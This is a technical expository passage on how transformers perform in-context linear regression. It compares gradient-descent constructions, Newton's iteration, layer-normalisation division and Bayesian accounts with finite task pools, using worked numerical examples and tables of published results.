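When the demonstrated inputs are linearly independent, every eigenvalue s of XXᵀ is positive. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions. Along the direction for s, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηs. This factor is between −1 and 1 as long as η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the residuals shrink to 0. The limit is therefore an exact fit in the span of the inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only such fit.

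For the earlier demonstration (3, 4) → 10, with η = 0.02, the first step moves w from (0, 0) to 0.02 × 10 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which is half of the minimum-norm fit (1.2, 1.6). These weights predict 5 for the demonstrated input, so the residual has fallen from 10 to 5 and the next step is half as long. The next two steps reach (0.9, 1.2) and (1.05, 1.4), which are 75% and 87.5% of the minimum-norm fit. Each step multiplies the residual by 1 − 25η, so η = 0.04 would reach the fit in one step, and any η above 0.08 would make the residual grow in magnitude.

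Starting from w = (1, 0), the same procedure ends at (1.84, 1.12), which also fits the demonstration exactly but is longer. The result depends on the starting point because gradient descent never changes the part of w that is orthogonal to the demonstrated inputs.

A second demonstration, (0.8, −0.6) → 1, shows why convergence can be slow. Its input is orthogonal to (3, 4) and has length 1, and the only rule that fits both demonstrations is (2, 1). XXᵀ now has eigenvalues 25 and 1. After three steps with η = 0.02, gradient descent has recovered 87.5% of the fit along the first input but only 6% along the second, where it needs 35 steps to reach half. A much larger step size would make the fit along (3, 4) diverge. The speed of convergence therefore depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

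Stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, k steps recover a share 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ of the fit, while ridge regression recovers s/(s + λ). Both shares are close to 1 when s is large and close to 0 when s is small. With only the demonstration (3, 4) → 10, three steps give exactly the ridge solution for λ = 25/7.

### How one attention layer takes one step

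Linear attention multiplies pairs of vectors and adds up the results, which is also what a gradient step requires. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues puts each demonstration into a single token, the vector (x, y), and the query into the token (x_query, 0). Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, write out a set of matrices that does the job:

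1. The key matrix and the query matrix keep the x part of a token and replace the y part with 0. The score of a demonstration is then the dot product x · x_query.
2. The value matrix replaces the x part with 0 and multiplies the y part by η.
3. The layer multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results over the demonstrations.

The last coordinate of the output is η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query). One gradient step from w = 0 gives weights equal to η times the sum of yᵢxᵢ, so its prediction for the query is the same number. For example, with η = 0.02, the demonstration (3, 4) → 10 and the query (1, 0), the score is 3 and the value is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the layer outputs 0.6. The gradient step gives the weights (0.6, 0.8), which also predict 0.6.

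To take further steps, the network needs the residuals. Von Oswald and colleagues get them by letting the layer update the demonstrations as well as the query, with the sign of the value matrix reversed. The layer then subtracts from each y what the new rule predicts for it, and the next layer can apply the same operation to what is left:

| Layers applied | y entry of the demonstration | y entry of the query | Weights this implies |
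|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 5 | −0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.9 | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.05 | (1.05, 1.4) |

Changing the sign of the query's entry at the end gives the prediction. The network changes the data rather than storing w in any layer, so the weights of the rule remain implicit. A different construction by Akyürek and colleagues stores w. It processes one demonstration at a time and uses several layers, including their feed-forward parts, for each step.

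The one-layer construction needs x and y in the same token, whereas Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues feed them in as separate items. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that an extra attention layer can first copy each pair into a single token. They also show how the method could handle nonlinear rules: a feed-forward part turns each input x into a vector of features m(x), and the attention layers then run gradient descent on a linear rule for those features. The smallest rule is then the one with the shortest weight vector in feature space, which may be quite different from the smallest linear rule for x itself.

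### What training finds in a single layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless problems with 10 demonstrations in 10 dimensions. They compared it with one gradient step, its size tuned to minimise the loss. On 10,000 new problems, the two methods agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and in how those predictions changed with the query. They still agreed when the researchers changed the scale of the inputs or of w, although both became less accurate.

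After a simple rescaling, they could also average the trained weights with the constructed ones without changing the loss. This is better evidence than matching outputs, because it shows that the trained layer and the construction are nearly the same network.

Three theoretical papers from 2023 explain this result. Mahankali and colleagues study inputs and task weights drawn from standard Gaussians, with noise of variance σ² in the outputs. They prove that the single layer with the lowest training loss takes one gradient step from w = 0. They first show that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge solution with λ = σ². The layer can't reach that solution, because ridge regression needs the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I and the layer can only multiply and add. Rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of all the outputs also leaves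 the problem unchanged. Given this symmetry, the best available approximation is a fixed multiple of Xᵀy.

Their formula for the best step size works out to 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²). Without noise, the expected error, divided by d as before, is 1 − n/(n + d + 1). For d = 20:

| Demonstrations | Minimum-norm fit | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.51 |
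| 40 | 0 | 0.34 |

The layer comes close to least squares when there are very few demonstrations, but is far from it when there are many, even with a step size tuned for each number of demonstrations.

Mahankali and colleagues also replace the linear rule with a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random Gaussian weights. The best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem. It does so largely because it can compute nothing better, so we can infer little from this result about what a more capable network would do.

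When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best single layer takes a preconditioned step, meaning that it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before moving. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derive this matrix for task weights from a standard Gaussian. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, it multiplies the averaged gradient by

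1/(v + (v + V)/n)

where V is the sum of the variances over all directions. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1. With very many demonstrations, the multipliers are 1/4 and 1, which cancel the difference in variance. With 10 demonstrations, they are about 0.20 and 0.63. The extra term shortens the step most in the weak direction, where few demonstrations give an unreliable estimate, and so acts somewhat like a ridge penalty.

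These two papers identify the best weights but don't show that training reaches them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) analyses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and an unlimited supply of prompts. If the starting weights have a particular form and are small enough, gradient flow converges to a global minimum with the same preconditioning matrix that Ahn and colleagues found. This isn't obvious, because the loss is not convex and training could have got stuck elsewhere.

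### Why a fixed matrix can't be the pseudoinverse

The minimum-norm fit is (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy. A trained layer of linear attention computes PXᵀy, where the matrix P is the same for every prompt. Both multiply Xᵀy by a matrix, but (XᵀX)⁺ has to be recomputed for each set of demonstrated inputs.

The prompts (3, 4) → 10 and (6, 8) → 20 carry the same information about w, and the minimum-norm fit for both is (1.2, 1.6). The pseudoinverse formula divides Xᵀy by 25 for the first prompt and by 100 for the second, so a layer with a fixed multiplier can't be right for both. For example, a multiplier of 0.04 gives the correct fit for the first prompt, 0.04 × 10 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), but for the second it gives 0.04 × 20 × (6, 8) = (4.8, 6.4), which is four times too large.

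The layer can still do well on average when prompts are long. With many demonstrations, XᵀX/n is close to the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how their coordinates vary, separately and together. The covariance matrix is the same for every training prompt, so the layer's weights can store an approximate inverse of it. Zhang and colleagues find that the remaining error depends on the length of the training prompts as well as the test prompt. If a layer is trained on 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, its predictions approach 40/61, or about 0.66, of the correct values as the test prompt gets longer. Extra demonstrations at test time can't correct this, because the factor is part of the trained weights.

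The approximation fails when the covariance changes. If all the inputs in a prompt grow by a factor of c, the layer's prediction is about c² times the right answer. This scaling does not affect least squares. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two are different algorithms, even though their predictions look similar on familiar prompts.

More varied training doesn't solve the problem for a single layer. Zhang and colleagues also let the variance of each coordinate change from prompt to prompt, drawing it from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Training again reaches a global minimum, but the layer's average prediction is only a third of the right answer, even with unlimited demonstrations. The layer uses the same matrix for every prompt, although prompts with different variances need different matrices. Its predictions are too small for most prompts because those with large variances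 would otherwise produce very large errors. Its squared error is still a third of what it would be if it always answered 0.

Larger networks do better. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional inputs whose coordinates all had variance 1. These networks coped with prompts whose variances were random but averaged 1, which a fixed matrix can't do. They failed when the researchers multiplied those variances by 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped at these larger scales, though the networks still fell short of least squares at a factor of 9. Within limits, a deep transformer evidently adapts its computation to the inputs in the prompt.

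### From one layer to many

Ahn and colleagues prove that L layers of linear attention, with weights of the right form, take exactly L preconditioned gradient steps, and the preconditioning matrix can differ between layers. Their results on which of these procedures training would favour are weaker for deeper networks. For two layers, they find a global minimum, but only among networks restricted to this form and to symmetric matrices. For more layers, they identify critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero, but these need not be minima. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure and the loss was close to 0, so these points may well be global minima.

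Preconditioning can also change which fit the steps converge to. With a fixed matrix P, the steps can leave the span of the demonstrated inputs. They converge to the exact fit with the smallest value of wᵀP⁻¹w, which is the ordinary squared length only when P is a multiple of the identity. If P shrinks the second coordinate of the gradient to a quarter, the steps for the prompt (3, 4) → 10 end at about (2.31, 0.77). The prediction for the query (1, 0) is then 2.31 instead of 1.2, and the prediction for the orthogonal query (4, −3) is 6.92 instead of 0. The iterative view therefore implies the Euclidean minimum-norm fit only for certain optimisers. In the multi-layer results of Ahn and colleagues, P is the inverse covariance of the inputs, so the steps converge to the exact fit whose outputs are smallest on average.

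The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant they call GD++ matched them much more closely. Each GD++ step updates the outputs and also multiplies each input by I − γXᵀX, for some small number γ. This shortens the inputs most in the directions where they are longest. With the inputs (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6) and γ = 0.02, the lengths 5 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.98, and the condition number of XᵀX falls from 25 to 6.5. The next gradient step makes more even progress in the two directions as a result.

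If GD++ converges, it still reaches the Euclidean minimum-norm fit. Its transformation leaves any query orthogonal to the demonstrated inputs unchanged, so the prediction for such a query stays at 0. The only exact linear fit that predicts 0 for all such queries is the minimum-norm one.

The evidence for GD++ in deeper networks is weaker than the evidence for gradient descent in one layer. To match a five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues tuned two GD++ parameters per layer, and an algorithm with ten tunable parameters can behave like a range of others. Averaging the trained weights with constructed ones also raised the loss, unlike in the one-layer case, so they couldn't show that the two networks worked the same way internally. Networks with softmax attention and other standard components matched the gradient-based account less closely than those with linear attention.

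### How many layers gradient descent needs

*Transformers as Statisticians* gives a precise layer count for ridge regression. The construction replaces the softmax with a simpler function, the ReLU, which turns negative scores into 0, and needs at most three heads per layer. To approximate the ridge prediction to within ε, it uses

L = ⌈2κ log(B/2ε)⌉ + 1

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up and B is a bound that depends on the sizes of the inputs and weights. The number κ is (β + λ)/(α + λ), where α and β are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n and the paper measures λ on the same per-demonstration scale. The count is proportional to κ, which can be very large.

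If B/2ε = 100 and β = 4, the formula gives 38 layers when α = 1 and there is no penalty. With fewer demonstrations than dimensions, XᵀX has eigenvalues equal to 0, so α must be 0. The formula then gives 379 layers for a penalty of λ = 0.1 and 3,695 for λ = 0.01. As λ approaches 0, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm fit and the number of layers grows without limit.

The difficulty is smaller than that last result suggests, because gradient descent from w = 0 never moves along the directions with eigenvalue 0. Its speed therefore depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. But that eigenvalue is often tiny when n is close to d, which makes gradient descent slow.

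A rough calculation shows that the 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues can't have been repeating one fixed gradient step in each layer. With 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of XᵀX typically run from about 3.4 to 117. Even with the best constant step size, 12 steps of gradient descent leave about half of the error in the slowest directions, whereas the network's squared error was 0.0006. The network could have come close to this accuracy with step sizes that vary from layer to layer. The best such schedule, known from numerical analysis, leaves at most about 3% of the error in any direction in this eigenvalue range, or a squared error of about 0.001. However, the same 12 layers also had to handle every shorter prompt, and these have different eigenvalues.

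### A faster route: Newton's iteration

Newton's iteration computes the inverse of a matrix S using only multiplication and subtraction. It starts from a rough guess M and repeatedly replaces it with

M′ = 2M − MSM

The error of the guess is I − SM. Substituting the formula gives I − SM′ = (I − SM)², so every iteration squares the error.

For the prompt (3, 4) → 10, S is the single number XXᵀ = 25, and its inverse is 0.04. Starting from M = 0.02, the first iteration gives 0.04 − 25 × 0.0004 = 0.03. The fit is XᵀMy, so these two guesses correspond to 50% and 75% of the minimum-norm weights. The table compares this with gradient descent from the same first estimate:

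| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 93.75% | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 93.75% | 99.6% | 0.0398 |

In general, if M starts as ηI, k iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps of size η. Seven iterations are therefore equivalent to 128 gradient steps, enough to reduce the error in the slowest directions of the 40-demonstration example to less than 0.1%.

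The iteration also works when S = XᵀX has no inverse. If M starts as a small multiple of S, it converges to the pseudoinverse S⁺. Along any direction where S has eigenvalue 0, M starts at 0 and the formula keeps it there. The resulting weights, S⁺Xᵀy, are the minimum-norm fit.

Mahankali and colleagues note that Giannou and colleagues (2023) describe how a transformer can represent Newton's iteration. Each update takes more computation than a gradient step because it multiplies whole matrices, and the network also has to store M in its residual stream. This construction doesn't show whether training finds anything like Newton's iteration, although GD++ has a similar kind of acceleration because each layer works on inputs that the previous layers have already evened out. Measurements between the layers of a trained network can help distinguish these methods, since plain gradient descent and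 Newton's iteration approach the fit at very different rates.

### Exact solutions and the problem of division

Solving a regression problem directly requires division, which attention can't do by itself. Iterative methods replace the division with many multiplications and additions. Akyürek and colleagues' Sherman–Morrison construction performs the division explicitly, so it needs one update per demonstration however uneven the eigenvalues are. But it has to store a d × d matrix, so the number of coordinates in each token's vector must grow in proportion to d².

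Trained networks seem to need shorter vectors than this construction does. Akyürek and colleagues varied the length of these vectors and found that networks came close to ridge-like solutions with about 16 coordinates for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The matrix alone has 64 and 256 entries, respectively. A network might spread a matrix over several tokens, so the comparison doesn't rule out every direct method, but it is evidence that trained networks don't use this construction.

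Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, obtains the division from layer normalisation. This standard transformer component subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. For example, the vector (4, 0.01, −0.01, −4) has mean 0 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 4/√2, because the two large entries dominate. Normalisation therefore turns the second entry into about 0.01 × √2/4, dividing a small number by 4 apart from the constant √2.

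Hagiwara uses this to fit a line with one input and an intercept. The least-squares prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)(x_query − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the demonstrated inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. The first of two layers subtracts the averages. The second computes C and V and divides by V through normalisation. The network needs only two heads per layer and four coordinates per token, though some of its weights must be extremely large to keep the entries at suitable sizes. An earlier version, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, works only for long prompts because the query contaminates the averages. The later version removes this restriction by masking the query.

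Training produced this solution in only some runs, and under favourable conditions. Hagiwara trained the networks to reproduce the least-squares prediction instead of the true output, and penalised the absolute size of some of the weights to encourage simple solutions. Hagiwara tested for division by V by checking whether the scaling applied by layer normalisation correlated with 1/V across new prompts. In each of the two studies, the correlation was above 0.9 in 2 of 10 training runs. In the earlier study, the most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51, so its good predictions evidently came from another method.

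Hagiwara suggests that the small size of these networks may explain why some of them found a closed-form solution, since two layers don't leave room for many gradient steps. A larger network might have less need for a closed-form solution. The prompts also had 50 demonstrations for two unknown weights, so the experiments don't test which rule a network uses when many rules fit the demonstrations exactly. With more than one input, the network would need to invert a matrix, which is much harder than dividing by a single variance.

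### What changes with depth

If a transformer improves its fit step by step, shallow networks should resemble an optimiser that has stopped early, and deeper ones should come closer to the minimum-norm fit. Akyürek and colleagues tested this with networks of 1 to 16 layers on noiseless 8-dimensional problems. They averaged the squared prediction difference over prompts with fewer than eight demonstrations and looked for the closest textbook method at each depth:

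| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2–4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The match at one layer is probably poor because Akyürek and colleagues put x and y in separate tokens, so no token holds a complete demonstration when the only attention layer processes them. A single layer therefore can't form the products yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query) required for a gradient step. Consistent with this, von Oswald and colleagues found that two layers trained on separate tokens matched one gradient step, not two.

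Early stopping would produce the ridge-like behaviour at intermediate depths, because a few gradient steps shrink the fit in much the same way as a penalty does, so the network need not apply a fixed λ. The approach to least squares at greater depth is less informative, because on these prompts the distance from the minimum-norm fit equals the network's excess error. The trend therefore shows that deeper networks are more accurate, which many kinds of algorithm would predict.

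The tests in which Garg and colleagues' network departed from least squares also support the iterative view. A procedure with a limited number of steps and a fixed step size should do badly when the inputs are much larger or smaller than in training. With η = 0.02, tripling the input (3, 4) makes gradient descent diverge, while shrinking it to a third means three steps recover only 16% of the fit. The network also failed on both larger and smaller inputs, and it did far better when w was rescaled, which does not affect the convergence of gradient descent. When the input variances were uneven, the network failed to learn the weights along the low-variance directions, which are also the last that gradient descent recovers.

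Other methods could fail in the same way. Newton's iteration also diverges if its first guess is too large for the inputs, and a network that had learned to approximate division over the usual range of values would probably be inaccurate outside that range. The failures therefore favour an approximate procedure adjusted to the training inputs over an exact solver, but they don't specifically support gradient descent over other approximate methods.

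## The view that the model makes a Bayesian estimate fitted to its training tasks

On the Bayesian view, the training tasks explain why training should favour the minimum-norm fit over the infinitely many other exact fits. An optimiser's steps describe how a network might approach a fit but don't explain this preference. A network trained on squared error does best if it averages the predictions of all the rules that could have produced the prompt, weighting each rule by its probability, which depends on how common the rule is in training and how well it fits the demonstrations. This average equals the minimum-norm prediction for one family of training tasks but not for others.

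### Why squared error leads to an average

Suppose the training tasks were only the three rules (1.2, 1.6), (10/3, 0) and (0, 2.5), all equally common. After the demonstration (3, 4) → 10, any of them could be the true rule, and for the query (1, 0) they give 1.2, 3.33 and 0. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of these answers, 1.51, although none of the rules gives that answer. Its expected squared error is 1.90, compared with 2.00 for a prediction of 1.2.

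The same holds for any prompt. If p is the prediction and y the right answer, then

E[(y − p)² | prompt] = Var(y | prompt) + (p − E[y | prompt])²

The first term doesn't depend on p, so the best prediction is the posterior mean, E[y | prompt]. Averaged over prompts, a network's error is therefore the lowest achievable error plus the average squared difference between its predictions and the posterior mean. Training pushes the network's predictions towards the posterior mean, but the network need not list rules or calculate probabilities to reach it.

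### From a Gaussian prior to the minimum norm

Let each coordinate of w be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and let the noise in the outputs have variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given the demonstrations is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²)

The first factor measures how well w fits the demonstrations, and the second is the task prior. Their product is a Gaussian in w, so its mean lies at its peak, where w minimises

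‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²

This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². For example, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 5, λ is 5 and the estimate for (3, 4) → 10 is again (1, 1.33). It predicts less than 10 for the demonstrated input because part of the 10 is probably noise. If the prior variance were 4, large weights would be more likely, so λ would fall to 1.25 and the weights would rise to (1.14, 1.52).

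As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and the estimate becomes the minimum-norm solution. The same result also follows directly when there is no noise. The exact fits are (1.2, 1.6) + t × (4, −3), and a prior that is the same in every direction around zero makes t and −t equally likely. Their average is therefore (1.2, 1.6), whether or not the prior is Gaussian.

The true rule need not be short for this to work. Suppose every training rule had length exactly 3. Only two would fit the demonstration, about (2.99, 0.26) and (−0.59, 2.94). Their average is again (1.2, 1.6), which can't be the true rule because its length is 2. It is the best estimate only because the parts of the two candidates that the demonstration doesn't determine cancel when averaged.

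### Other priors give other answers

If the first weight has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, a large first weight is less surprising than an equally large second one. For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, the noiseless estimate is

ŵ = ΣXᵀ(XΣXᵀ)⁻¹y

In the example this is (12, 4) × 10/52, or about (2.31, 0.77). It is the exact fit that minimises w₁²/4 + w₂² instead of w₁² + w₂². The table compares it with other priors:

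| Task prior | Estimate after (3, 4) → 10 | Query (1, 0) | Query (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every direction, centred on 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Variances 4 and 1, centred on 0 | (2.31, 0.77) | 2.31 | 6.92 |
| Same in every direction, centred on (1, 0) | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 4 |
| Only multiples of (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 |

The wrong prior can increase the error. With variances of 4 and 1 and a standard Gaussian query, the expected squared error after this demonstration is 1.92 for the Bayesian estimate and 3.84 for the minimum-norm fit.

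Gradient descent also reaches the second estimate with a suitable preconditioning matrix and the third with a different starting point. A network could therefore store its prior in the settings of an optimiser, so the iterative and Bayesian views are compatible. But the Bayesian view conflicts with the idea that transformers have a built-in preference for small weights. Under the Bayesian view, changing the training tasks while keeping the same architecture should change the fit.

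### Experiments that change the noise or the tasks

Akyürek and colleagues trained networks on 8-dimensional problems with different combinations of noise variance σ² and prior variance τ². They compared the networks' predictions with those of ridge regression at a range of penalties, using prompts with fewer than eight demonstrations. For every combination, the best-matching penalty was the Bayes-optimal one, σ²/τ². As in the noiseless case, a close match mainly shows that training worked. But the result counts against a fixed preference for the minimum-norm fit, because the penalty changed with the training data.

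The Bayesian view also explains the noise peak that Garg and colleagues found. They trained their network only on noise-free prompts, so its training data implied σ² = 0 and no penalty. A Bayesian estimate with the wrong noise level would produce the same peak, so the peak doesn't favour the minimum-norm account over the Bayesian one.

In another experiment, Garg and colleagues trained a network on 20-dimensional rules with only three nonzero weights. They compared it with Lasso, a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so favours sparse rules. In the table, the errors for the network and Lasso were measured, and the other two rows come from theory. A method that always answers 0 again scores 1.

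| Method | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm fit | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Posterior mean | 0 | 0 |

The network clearly learned to use the sparsity, which the minimum-norm fit ignores, but with 5 demonstrations it was still far from the Bayesian optimum. There are 1,140 ways to choose three coordinates out of 20. With four or more noiseless demonstrations, a wrong choice almost never fits, because it has only three adjustable weights to satisfy at least four equations. A method that tried all 1,140 choices would therefore find the true rule exactly. Neither Lasso nor the network does anything equivalent, so changing the prior moved the network only part of the way toward the Bayesian optimum.

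Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions computed by random two-layer neural networks, then tested it on prompts generated by linear rules. Its error was 0.34 with 20 demonstrations, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100, while the transformer trained on linear rules reached 0.02 with 20. The Bayesian view predicts this difference, since a model that has to allow for many nonlinear functions needs more evidence to identify a linear one.

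### A finite pool of training tasks

Most of these experiments drew a new rule for every training prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a pool of M weight vectors from a standard Gaussian and reused them throughout training. The problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 demonstrations and a noise variance of 0.25. With a finite pool there are two candidate priors, the pool itself and the Gaussian it came from, and each has its own posterior mean:

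- The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, averages the vectors in the pool. It weights each vector wᵢ in proportion to exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖²/2σ²).
- Ridge regression with λ = σ² is the posterior mean for the Gaussian.

In a simple example, the pool contains two rules, (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the noise variance is 1. For the demonstration (3, 4) → 10, the first rule has an error of 0 and the second an error of 2, so their weights are in the ratio 1 to exp(−2), or about 0.88 to 0.12. The dMMSE estimate is (1.76, 1.12), while ridge regression gives (1.15, 1.54). If the true rule is in the pool, dMMSE will usually converge to it faster than ridge regression. If it isn't, the dMMSE estimate is still a weighted average of the pool's rules, however many demonstrations there are, while ridge regression approaches the true rule.

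With pools of up to about 64 tasks, an 8-layer network behaved like dMMSE and did poorly on new tasks. As the pool grew, both the network and dMMSE approached ridge regression, but the network did so with far fewer tasks. It became far better than dMMSE at new tasks but had a higher error on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more prompts without enlarging the pool. The extra training made the network rely more on the pool if the pool was smaller than a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With larger pools, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold was roughly proportional to the dimension, at about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions.

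Smoothing the prior over the training tasks doesn't explain this. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the dMMSE prior with a narrow Gaussian centered on it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better. When they drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold approached the best estimator for that distribution rather than ridge regression.

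Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the posterior mean for the actual training distribution is dMMSE. This is a problem for the simplest version of the Bayesian view. dMMSE has the lowest possible training error for every finite pool of training tasks, so squared error alone can't explain why a network would learn ridge regression instead.

### Moving between memorised tasks and general regression

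One possible explanation is that the general method is simpler. To use dMMSE with 32,768 tasks in 8 dimensions, a network has to store at least approximate values of 262,144 numbers, while ridge regression needs only a procedure and a penalty.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) followed two-layer networks through training. Networks trained on pools of up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, those trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended in between, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it toward dMMSE, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. The paper calls this pattern "transient ridge".

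Carroll and colleagues explain it with a result from Bayesian statistics about how a preference between two solutions changes with the number of samples, m. Up to smaller terms, the more accurate solution wins once

m × (difference in loss) > log m × (difference in complexity)

For instance, if the losses differ by 0.01 and the complexities by 10, the simpler solution is favoured until m reaches about 9,100. A larger pool narrows the gap in loss and makes memorising more complex, so the switch comes later. The researchers measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count, which they estimated from how fast the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. For networks that memorised, the coefficient grew with the pool and overtook the value for ridge regression at around the pool sizes where transient ridge appeared. However, the estimates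 levelled off above 32 tasks, which the theory did not predict. Gradient-based training is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only an analogy here.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They model a network's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which is dMMSE in the case of regression, and a generalising one, which is ridge regression. The share p of the memorising predictor after T training steps follows

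log(p/(1 − p)) = γT^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss and ΔK is its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, they compress the code and data that each predictor needs, then raise the compressed size to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. For linear regression, the resulting formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions, including under training conditions that they had not used for fitting.

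The formula implies that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the size of the pool. An apparent threshold could then be just the largest pool that a network has time to memorise. In a simpler task, where a network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with large pools, contrary to the claim that such networks only move towards the general solution. But Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network four times as long on regression and found that its threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, did not move. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why the switch stops happening above a certain pool size, but mention limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons.

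Capacity seems to matter. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, making the smaller network deeper or its vectors longer raised the threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more. The prior that a network appears to use therefore depends on the network and the length of training as well as the tasks.

### An exactly solvable case

Theorists can calculate how much training data and how many tasks a single layer of linear attention needs. As before, the layer multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by a fixed d × d matrix Γ. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives the layer's error on new tasks after it is trained to convergence on a fixed set of N prompts built from k distinct tasks. The formulas hold in the limit of large d and match simulations with d = 100.

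The interesting changes happen when n and k are proportional to d and N is proportional to d². Letey (2025) gives the intuition in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*. Estimating how the inputs vary takes a number of demonstrations proportional to d, learning how the tasks vary takes a similar number of tasks, and fitting the d² entries of Γ takes about d² prompts.

Lu and colleagues test for memorising by subtracting the layer's error on training tasks from its error on new ones. With long prompts and plenty of training data, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − k/d and is zero once k exceeds d. A natural explanation is that Γ can store the directions in which the training tasks vary but is too small to store the individual tasks. Any d independent tasks cover every direction. dMMSE would need the number of tasks to grow exponentially with d to close the gap.

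The threshold in deep networks is also proportional to d but much higher, at roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension compared with one for a single linear layer. The two figures come from different tests. Lu and colleagues measure the gap in error between new and old tasks, while Raventós and colleagues look at the effect of additional training. Deep networks can also memorise individual tasks, which a single linear layer can't. When Lu and colleagues tested a transformer with two blocks of softmax and feed-forward layers, the gap approached zero at slightly fewer than d tasks.

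The theory also predicts double descent, but this is not the peak that appears when noisy demonstrations are about as numerous as the dimensions:

| | Peak of the minimum-norm fit | Peak in the linear-attention theory |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | Demonstrations in one prompt, n | Prompts in the training set, N |
| Where the error peaks | n = d | N = d² |
| Position for d = 20 | 20 demonstrations | 400 training prompts |
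| What the fit determines | The task's weights w | The layer's matrix Γ |

The similarity arises because training the layer is itself a linear regression with about d² unknowns. With many tasks and long prompts, its error therefore follows the minimum-norm formula with n/d replaced by N/d². With a noise variance of 0.01, the error is 0.2 at N = 0.9d², 1.01 at 0.99d² and 0.02 at 2d², including the noise in the query's own output. This peak is not evidence that a network applies the minimum-norm rule to its demonstrations. Lu and colleagues expect it to disappear when every training step uses fresh prompts, which is true of Garg and colleagues' experiments and nearly true of large language model training.

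### Tasks with structure

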